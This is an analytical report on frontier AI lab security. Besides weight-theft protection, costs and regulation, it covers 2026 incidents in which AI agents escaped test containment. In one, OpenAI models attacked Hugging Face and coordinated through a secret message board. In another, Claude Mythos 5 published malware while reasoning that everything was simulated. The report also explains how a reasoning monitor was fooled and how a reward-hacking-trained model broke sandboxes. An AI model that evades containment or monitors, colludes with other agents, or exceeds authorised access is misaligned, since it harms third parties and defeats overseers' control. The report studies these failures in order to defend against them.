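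Sceptics can also read the lack of reported weight thefts in two ways, but they can't use it to support both at once. One reading is that ordinary layers of security have been enough so far, so the expense of SL5 can wait. The other is that the weights may already have been stolen, so society should prepare for other people having them.

All four readings fit the facts, so the lack of a known theft is by itself a poor argument for any of them. The relaxed reading is the weakest, because it assumes that the defences have been tested and have held. The Microsoft case also counts against it, since a state's hackers got past the ordinary defences of a company with far more security staff than most labs.

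Past theft of models would be a reason to prepare for misuse, but it would not make future security pointless. Even if a thief had taken every model made before 2026, those models would lose much of their value as better ones appeared, and a lab could still protect its next model.

Better evidence is possible. Reviewers with access to a lab's internal systems could answer Anthropic's objection and look for signs of old intrusions. Decoy files would reveal some thieves, and a watermark in the weights could identify a stolen copy if one were found. If such measures, together with a duty to report findings, raised the chance of a theft becoming public from 20 to 80 per cent, the same lack of reported thefts would lower a 30 per cent estimate that one had occurred to 8 per cent.

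## AI systems that cross the boundary from inside

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had reached other organisations' computers during tests. A lab's boundary therefore has to contain the models inside it as well as keep human intruders out.

Preventing theft of a model's weights and preventing an AI agent from controlling outside machines require partly different controls. An egress limit of 10 kilobytes a second would make stealing the weights very slow, but it would still let out about three pages of text every second, more than enough for an agent to send commands to another company's machines. Stopping those commands would require a complete block on outside connections or a system that checks what the agent is doing.

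### What happened between July and September 2026

The first case became public on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported OpenAI's admission that it was behind an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills, with some safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. The models were trying to get the solutions to a cybersecurity test, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

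OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research spend six days on its premises examining the case. In late August they published a 91-page analysis alongside OpenAI's own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Thousands of agents had worked together by exchanging more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

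OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside partner's test environment had been left connected to the internet by mistake. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, which had gone unnoticed since January.

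On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. This time the model's internet access was intentional.

In the last case, also at OpenAI, monitors caught a research model on 20 September exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

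People often describe all of these as escapes, but the boundary was in a different state each time.

| Case | State of the boundary |
|---|---|
| OpenAI models reach Hugging Face | Broken: the models got out of an environment meant to be sealed |
| Four Anthropic cases | Misconfigured: a partner's test environment was online by mistake |
| UK AI Security Institute test | Never there: the model had internet access on purpose |
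| OpenAI research model, September | Misconfigured: the model found the error and exploited it |

A stronger sandbox might have prevented the first case but would not have helped in the third. In the Anthropic cases, someone needed to check the connection before the test began.

These are only the best-documented cases. The Decoder reported that METR had recorded dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that its agents had escaped from test environments in at least 80 incidents. Neither figure shows how many of the incidents did any harm.

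### Anthropic's single layer

Anthropic concluded that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration was wrong, little else kept the model off the internet. Anthropic had overlooked such tests, especially those run by outside partners, in a company-wide hardening programme that spring.

Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the incidents it reported on 30 July, because they took place in a partner's environment. This is true in a narrow sense, but a lab that gives a partner access to an unreleased model with its cyber safeguards removed also depends on the partner's boundary, much as it depends on its suppliers to vet contractors.

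Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own, while it added more safeguards. The main safeguard is an automated monitor that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets online. The monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes and began using unreleased models to look for weaknesses in those sandboxes.

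Partners who test models without the usual cyber safeguards now have to commit to similar rules:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and the partner checks the isolation before each one.
- The model first tries to escape under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- The partner confirms that the task can be solved, because a model given an impossible task often looks for a way around it.
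- The prompt sets out which systems the model may touch.
- A monitor that knows those limits watches the run and ends it if the model breaks them.

Anthropic also wants partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," which still applies if someone has left a connection open. If a model is instead told "You do not have internet access" when a connection is open, it may treat real websites as part of the exercise.

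In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. After a fuller investigation, it withdrew that explanation as too generous. It now blames the models' recklessness in pursuing the task and their biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue.

The models differed a good deal in how they responded to evidence that their targets were real. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly stating in its written reasoning that none of this was real. When Anthropic replayed the run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway because it assumed the company was part of the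 exercise. It went ahead much less often in replays with clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped by itself once it recognised that the systems were real, but it carried on in most replays.

Such behaviour can matter even when it is rare. The three incidents reported in July involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, which Anthropic found by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests where the model might have had internet access. A model that behaved well in 99.99 per cent of 141,000 tests would still misbehave in about 14, so a lab cannot rely on good behaviour alone. A lab's search for misbehaviour can also miss cases, as Anthropic's first search did. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

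The company then checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents. The new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the same kinds of behaviour. But another monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The same bad argument would have defeated both the model's own restraint and the monitor meant to back it up. When layers share a weakness like this, several of them give little more protection than one.

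### OpenAI takes its training offline

OpenAI first responded by stopping its frontier models from running in research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then restored these uses one at a time. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

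The company described new network controls designed to prevent a single compromise from letting a model reach the internet. It also extended its monitoring, which it estimated used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity monitored. The system was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work.

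At 10 megabytes a second, a thief could take 36 gigabytes of weights in an hour, less than a third of the 125-gigabyte compressed file in the earlier example. But an hour may be long enough for an agent to do serious damage to another company.

In *Path to Astra* on 1 September, OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A sandbox is a well-protected system too, so a lab testing such a model is containing it with the kind of software that the model is good at breaking.

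The September incident came about a month after OpenAI announced the new controls. One layer failed, but the monitors detected what the model was doing. Stopping the model seems to have been harder, since TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed.

During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally this documentation would be a "safety case", the kind of full, evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power require. OpenAI called this an aspiration and accepted that it would be hard to make a safety case for AI as rigorous as those.

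By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had made three larger changes. It now trains frontier models with no live internet access. It continually tests the containment by having teams of its own models try to escape. And a central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the output of frontier research models also stops, so a fault in the system should no longer leave a model running.

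The 35 seconds begin when a person or program gives the instruction. If a model reaches the internet, the system pauses the work automatically, which removes most of the delay in the clearest cases. If a model does damage without reaching the internet, a person or program still has to notice it first.

In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that continual testing by the company's strongest models had found gaps in the strengthened boundaries. Finding gaps this way is better than waiting for an accident, but the method assumes that the models doing the testing try their hardest, report everything they find and do not share the contained model's blind spots.

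EconoTimes noted that OpenAI did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach. The strictest rules apply only during research. Once a model passes a safety review, employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems. OpenAI then depends on its monitors, limits to the model's access and how the model behaves.

### Is an AI agent an insider?

An AI agent that works for a lab's staff has a login, permissions and a job, like any employee. Thiergart has argued that labs should treat their models as a new type of insider, and others have since applied the idea to governments. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) points out that American officials already define insider risk to include harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so applying the definition to an AI system doesn't require proof that the system intends anything.

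However, most of the rules built on that definition refer to "a person" or to "personnel". Pistillo and colleagues worry that no insider-risk programme clearly covers the AI models now running on classified American military networks. They want the government to adapt its existing practices for staff to these models. It would test each model in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, and add controls that prevent harm even if the model gets past the tests and the monitors. A model that behaved badly would lose its access pending a formal review.

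Their paper came out in June, a month before the Hugging Face disclosure. Most of their evidence then came from experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour, and they acknowledged that models might not act that way in ordinary use. The summer's incidents involved real systems, but they also happened in tests where models were told to hack something and had fewer safeguards than usual.

Those models were not quite insiders either, because they had no authorised access to the systems they reached. In July, OpenAI described a less dramatic case that is closer to an insider. An agent working for one employee noticed that something it had been using was missing. It searched that employee's other machines and then, without good reason, tried and failed to get into colleagues' machines. OpenAI rated this low severity, but when it replayed the case, its improved monitoring missed it.

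Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, compare the risks from AI and human insiders more carefully than Pistillo and colleagues, who go too far in calling the two risks "functionally indistinguishable". Martin used to run the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure, and Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute.

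They think the comparison between AI systems and employees holds for access. Employees tend to collect permissions over time because nobody cancels the old ones, and the same can happen to an AI system. An AI system may also process far more information than any one employee, so it can do more damage with its legitimate access. This supports giving agents narrow, temporary permissions, which might also have stopped the contractors who reached Mythos Preview.

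Most known human insiders turn against their organisation after joining it, as Ding did at Google. An AI system can likewise change after an organisation starts using it, because of an update, a series of small edits to its instructions or interference by an outsider. Checking people before they join and AI systems before they are deployed is therefore not enough.

Vetting is hard to apply to an AI system, which has no criminal record, former employers or debts to check. Martin and Mercer can offer only loose substitutes, such as the system's training data and its scores on honesty tests. Anthropic's experience suggests that these substitutes are weak, since its pre-release tests did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave.

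Accountability is even harder to apply to AI systems. The threat of prison may deter an engineer from stealing files, but it is unclear whether an AI system can be held accountable at all. Martin and Mercer suggest deterring the outsiders who might manipulate it, but this would not stop a model that misbehaves without being manipulated. Investigators of human insiders can also draw on more than a century of research into human behaviour, but there is no comparable body of knowledge about AI.

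Some of the differences between models and employees help the lab. Anthropic returned its models many times to the moment they crossed the boundary to find out what would have changed their decisions, which nobody can do with an employee who has stolen something. It could also read the models' reasoning, although the Mythos 5 case shows how misleading that can be.

A thousand agents running the same model share its faults, so one dishonest agent is stronger evidence about the others than one dishonest engineer is about their colleagues. Martin and Mercer wrote in 2025 that AI systems generally did not interact with one another, except in teams that people had set up. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents were passing messages on a secret board. An insider programme that looks for one suspicious employee at a time would be poor at catching such a group.

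### Stricter isolation or more than isolation?

People who want stricter isolation can point out that only the July case at OpenAI clearly involved a model breaking out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed. In the other cases, someone had left a gap or chosen not to have a boundary. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. It also reviewed recent tests run in its own sandboxes and found that models had exploited some configuration errors, but it found no case of a model breaking through to outside systems or compromising them.

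Supporters can add that none of these environments had an air gap, since the models reached the internet. The draft SL5 standard would put the most dangerous models behind an air gap. On this view, the summer's events showed what happens without a hardened boundary, and OpenAI's decision to train offline was a late step towards building one.

Sceptics answer that boundaries often fail because of configuration errors. Correct configuration would have prevented almost any breach. OpenAI made its September error only weeks after the Hugging Face reports, when it had good reason to be careful. Axios reported that researchers believed better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Both labs have moved some way towards this position. OpenAI concluded that isolated environments could not contain highly capable models by themselves, and Anthropic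 called secure infrastructure only one of several necessary layers.

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, concluded that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety, and he wants defenders to have broad access to AI. His company was the victim, but its business also depends on sharing models openly. Wider access might have helped other companies defend themselves against OpenAI's agents, but it would not have contained the agents.

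The sceptics are right that isolation is not enough, mainly because labs build agents to work with other systems. But the layers of defence the sceptics would rely on instead are not very strong yet. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far these figures apply outside a simulation, but even a much lower rate would be worrying in tests that a lab runs thousands of times.

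Some evidence suggests that better training can reduce the problem. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, and the model became willing to break out of a simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly. But removing such tasks is difficult. In a review that spring, Anthropic had flagged more than a tenth of its training environments for faults of various kinds.

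Strict isolation is therefore most valuable early on, while a lab is still learning how a new model behaves and doesn't need to connect it to anything. It loses much of its value when staff start using the model with internet access. OpenAI uses a safety review to decide when that happens, and the review is only as reliable as its tests. Anthropic's tests had missed the faults in Mythos 5 partly because nobody had thought to test a model on a task that mixed real and simulated clues and had no permitted solution.

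## What a hardened perimeter would cost and who should provide it

Someone can accept that a hardened perimeter would make theft less likely and still think that its drawbacks outweigh this benefit, or that the wrong people would end up running it. Most of the evidence on drawbacks concerns lost time and awkward working conditions, with very little on money.

### What each level asks of staff

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the friction at a lab that wants to protect its research ideas as well as its weights.

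| Level | Examples of what staff would notice | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Encrypted devices, approved browser extensions, security training | Very little, and many labs may do this already |
| 3 | No personal devices or external drives for research, clear desks, limits on copying and pasting, spot checks | Noticeable, but familiar in defence contracting |
| 4 | Disconnected research networks, remote work only from approved places, limits on foreign travel, review of publications and social media | Changes how the company operates |
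| 5 | No remote work on protected ideas, government-style clearances, separate buildings and staff, perhaps living quarters on site | Security comes before convenience, without exceptions |

Some of the level 4 rules would seem strange outside an intelligence agency. Staff must report certain relationships, take holidays and rotate their duties. The last two rules exist because a scheme that depends on one person's presence may be discovered while that person is away. A ban on AI coding assistants that run on outside machines would hurt most software companies, but a frontier lab can run its own model inside the perimeter.

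At level 5, the rules hold even when a critical system has failed. During an outage, most technology companies instead give engineers whatever access they need to get the service running again.

The experts whom RAND consulted generally agreed that strong security was both needed and expensive. They disagreed mainly about whether a particular company's secrets were worth the disruption.

Protecting ideas disrupts a lab's work more than protecting weights does. A lab can move its weights into an enclave while most employees work much as before, but guarding its ideas at level 4 requires changing the daily work of everyone who knows them. A lab that can tolerate only limited disruption should therefore start with the weights, although Aschenbrenner, who considers algorithmic secrets more urgent, would disagree.

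Estimates of how much a hardened perimeter would slow research are weak. Aschenbrenner assumed a 10 per cent slowdown for the sake of argument, and RAND's panel on algorithmic insights included only one AI researcher. Anthropic's prototypes for air-gapped work should eventually provide better figures.

### Anthropic's hardening programme

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team decided the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The company's Mythos models were capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and AI agents were working inside the company on a scale its older access controls could not handle.

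The company began a hardening programme that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

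Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data. Standing access is permission that does not expire after a single task. The company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so data can leave only by a route someone has allowed. Internal services must now verify each other's identity before they communicate. The company also retired some old infrastructure and became better at spotting unexpected behaviour on its machines.

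If each of the 150 engineers spent ten weeks on this, they did about 29 years of work in total. Even at $1 million per engineer per year, that would be less than $30 million, well under half the reported cost of training GPT-4. Anthropic probably lost more from the features it did not build and the research it put off, but it gives no figure for that loss.

The programme improved Anthropic's defences but left large gaps. It missed the tests run by outside partners, and the December reviews still put the company at or just below SL3. If that rating is right, months of priority work got a leading lab only to about the middle of RAND's scale. SL4 and SL5 also need buildings and vetting systems, which a lab can't produce in one spring by reassigning engineers.

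### A six-week delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Anthropic delayed it mainly to secure the weights better and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). No incident prompted the decision. A forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), reproduces the main passage of the announcement.

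Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". He wrote that leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The delay uses up about 12 to 23 per cent of a six- to 12-month lead over China, and almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival.

The true cost may be smaller. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter thought a fake pause would be risky because an employee would probably expose it.

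Amodei's passage about the six weeks concerns pretraining, although CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described them as a delay in releasing a model. He described a separate pause in the general release of new frontier models, which Anthropic introduced because its filters against misuse were not good enough. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

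Both leading labs had already lost some time to pauses in the summer. OpenAI's lasted two weeks. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. According to Anthropic, it paused only the riskier training environments for those models, and most of this training had resumed by the end of August. These pauses followed incidents with AI agents, so the time was lost more to containing models than to preventing theft.

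### One company pays and everyone benefits

A lab that hardens its perimeter bears the full expense and delay, while much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose a theft would cost the lab $5 billion and everyone else $50 billion. A measure that cuts the yearly chance of theft from 20 to 2 per cent saves the lab an average of $0.9 billion a year and everyone else $9 billion. If the measure costs $3 billion a year, its benefit to society far exceeds its cost, but a lab that considers only its own finances won't buy it.

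Rivals make the problem worse, because a thief who wants a frontier model can target whichever lab has the weakest security. Suppose four labs have similar models, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a year. The table shows what happens as labs cut their risk to 2 per cent.

| Labs that improve their security | Chance that at least one of the four loses its weights |
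|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| One | 50% |
| Two | 39% |
| Three | 25% |
| All four | 8% |

The first lab to act lowers the overall risk by nine percentage points and the last by 17, so each lab's spending does more good when the others have already spent. A lab whose model is far ahead has a better reason to act alone, because a thief can't get an equivalent elsewhere. But this reason lasts only while the lab stays ahead, and strict security may slow it down.

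Amodei accepted in his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that commercial incentives can lead to a race to the bottom. His answer is a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and others copy it to compete for staff and customers. In the second essay, he says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a good practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations.

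This account comes from an interested party, although the mechanism is plausible. The mechanism probably works less well for security than for other practices, because a candidate can read a published safety report but can't see whether a lab has found all the stray copies of its weights. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) also objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead the race to the top, and so draws others into both races. He considers the "top" badly inadequate.

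Legal liability could move some of the shared cost back to the lab. Amodei wants AI companies to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. If courts applied this to carelessly guarded weights, companies would have more reason to spend money protecting them. But a company can't pay damages greater than its worth, and a court might blame the thief instead. Mowshowitz also supports liability, but thinks it isn't enough on its own.

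### What companies have promised

Twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025. These are policies for recognising dangerous abilities in a company's models and responding to them, including by protecting the weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

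Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most could improve a good deal without inventing new practices. The scores measure what companies had written down, and a lab may do more or less than it promises.

The promises leave companies a lot of freedom. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. It was often unclear who had the final say.

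The security standards in the frameworks in force in 2025 fell well short of SL5. Google DeepMind recommended roughly SL4 for models that could largely automate AI research. Anthropic said a future standard would protect against states but had not yet specified it. OpenAI said it would define its highest security standard later.

All three frameworks also addressed what competitors might do. OpenAI and Anthropic each reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a rival went ahead without comparable ones, on conditions such as saying so publicly. Google DeepMind presented its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which would work only if others adopted them. These clauses are reasonable for one company, since a lab may achieve little by spending years on security while a careless rival takes the lead. But if every lab has such a clause, the least careful one can lower the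 standard for all of them.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the makers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company can show compliance by signing the Act's code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Under the code, each signatory specifies which attackers its security is meant to stop. These attackers must include insiders and non-state outsiders, which is close to RAND's SL3. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

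California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, including for models they use only internally. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights against theft and tampering. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. That fine is tiny compared with the cost of SL5, and a company can reduce its exposure by committing to less in its framework.

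At the federal level, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

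Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in early December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

Hashim and colleagues also compared three proposals in Congress as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

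| Proposal | Who tests models | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards and possible limits on the pace of development |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A model needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

None of the three would override stronger state laws. In July, by contrast, the original FRONTIER Act aimed to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

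The power to block a release doesn't stop anyone from copying the weights beforehand. A regulator could make good security a condition of approval, but a lab may use a model internally for months before asking to release it. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to covering that period, because government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in early 2027, they would begin in the second half of 2028, perhaps a year or more after the models that most need protection arrive.

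Amodei proposes five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and controls on the overall pace of development. Protection against theft isn't one of the five, although auditors could check it. Controls on pace would help indirectly, because if every American lab had to stop for security work at the same time, none would lose ground to the others.

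### Three ways to run it

A company could guard its models alone, work with the intelligence agencies, or hand its most dangerous work to a single state-backed project. The table shows who would do what under each option.

| | Company alone | Company with agencies | State-backed project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vets staff | The company | The government, for the most sensitive jobs | The government |
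| What the defenders know about attackers | Their own records and commercial reports | Some classified warnings as well | Whatever the agencies know |
| Who decides how the model is used | The company, within the law | The company, under some government influence | The government |
| Who can inspect it | Auditors and regulators | The same people, except for classified parts | Cleared officials and legislators |

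A company that guards its own models can act quickly, as Anthropic did in April, and its engineers understand the systems better than any official. It can also employ people from many countries without asking permission. Up to about SL3, a well-run company needs little outside help. Above that level, it lacks information and legal powers. It can't read foreign intelligence services' messages to learn whom they are trying to recruit, and American law generally stops private employers from giving staff lie detector tests. It also has the incentive problem, because its managers must justify every delay to investors.

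Agencies could fill some of these gaps by warning labs about particular attackers, vetting key staff and testing the defences with attempted break-ins. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some measures at levels 4 and 5 may be impossible without government help, and advise companies that might need level 5 to explore partnerships early. Under the federal AI Action Plan of July 2025, the defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies are supposed to help leading developers guard against hackers and insiders. But AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, classes the plan as applying mainly to the government, so labs can decline the help.

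The agencies have other interests in the models. In June 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations described reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. An agency that finds a flaw while testing a lab's defences might want to keep it secret to use in attacks on others. A lab that helps with those attacks also becomes a more obvious target for retaliation.

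Cooperation can also turn into control. In the same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that the department cited national security concerns without defining them. The models returned on 1 July, but the order shows how quickly a government can cite security to decide who may use a model. A lab could lose many of its best people under a similar rule for research staff.

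Even so, for a lab that wants to reach SL4 or SL5, help from the agencies is easier to justify than either alternative. The agencies can provide what companies most clearly lack, and they can start with narrow tasks such as vetting and threat warnings. A written agreement could require an agency to tell the lab about every flaw it finds there.

### Would one national project be safer?

A single state-backed project would have the government's budget and legal powers. It would also end the race between American labs, so it would not have to cut corners to beat a domestic rival. Aschenbrenner expects the most capable systems to need something close to this. The Manhattan Project had all these advantages, but Soviet spies still stole the design of the plutonium bomb.

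A single project would also be a larger target, because a thief or saboteur could concentrate on one place. To separate the possible losses, suppose four companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being successfully attacked in a year, and the combined project has the same chance.

| | Four companies | One project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one attack succeeds | 34% | 10% |
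| Chance that attackers reach everything in the same year | 0.01% | 10% |
| Average share of all secrets lost in a year | 10% | 10% |

If the four companies have similar models, a thief needs only one of them, so the first row matters most. The single project is then safer unless being a more attractive target raises its yearly risk above 34 per cent. For sabotage, the second row matters more, because if one of four companies is damaged, the other three can keep working. A collection of research secrets falls somewhere between these two cases.

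The comparison also depends on whether the project replaces the companies. If they continue to develop their own frontier models, a thief has five targets instead of four. A project spread over several data centres would be less exposed to sabotage, but would need more guards and more links between sites. Merging four companies' staff, code and buildings would take time, and copies of the weights could easily go missing during the move.

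### Who watches the people inside?

Stricter secrecy makes wrongdoing inside a lab harder to see. RAND's level 2 for algorithmic insights includes protection for whistleblowers, but the higher levels make whistleblowing harder. At level 4 the company reviews what its employees publish and may plant slightly different false details in copies of a document to trace a leak. These methods catch an employee who warns a journalist about a dangerous model as easily as one who sells its design. In a state project much of the information would be classified, and an employee who took it to a newspaper could go to prison.

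Outside scrutiny has been useful at the labs. Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face incident comes from OpenAI's report and from the outside researchers it let in. A government project might have investigated just as thoroughly, but it would have been under less pressure to publish the results.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose letting trusted independent experts inside the perimeter to conduct audits with deep access to confidential information, including a company's information security. The most sensitive material would stay on site, where only some of the auditors could read it under strict confidentiality agreements. Boards and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, and the public a summary.

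Banks and other companies already share secrets with auditors in this way. But each auditor is one more person with access, and to judge the whole company, the audit team may need to see information from compartments that the lab keeps separate. Brundage and colleagues also describe four levels of assurance and consider the top two unachievable for now. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

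According to CyberScoop, Anthropic has gone further than occasional audits by giving evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. A lab working at SL5 would have to vet these evaluators as strictly as its own staff. If the government did the vetting, it could keep out its critics by refusing them clearance, so someone independent of both the lab and the agencies would need to review refusals.

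Secrecy matters more when the model inside is so powerful. A perimeter controls who can copy the model, but has much less effect on what the people in charge do with it. In the past, someone who wanted to spy on a whole population or rig an election needed many people to cooperate, and some of them might refuse or talk. A small group with sole control of a very capable model might need far fewer. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Amodei himself had warned that democracies could abuse powerful AI, and that he supported civil liberties legislation to prevent it.

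Leaky security would be a poor remedy, because a stolen copy is more likely to go to a rival state or a criminal gang than to the public. Rules on how the model is used would do more good. The two-person rule, for example, could require approval from people who answer to different institutions, and auditors could read the records of what the model's controllers asked it to do. Such rules are easier to enforce when several labs have comparable models, because officials who misuse one risk being noticed by people with another. A single national project would remove that check, and its overseers would work for the same government that controlled the model.
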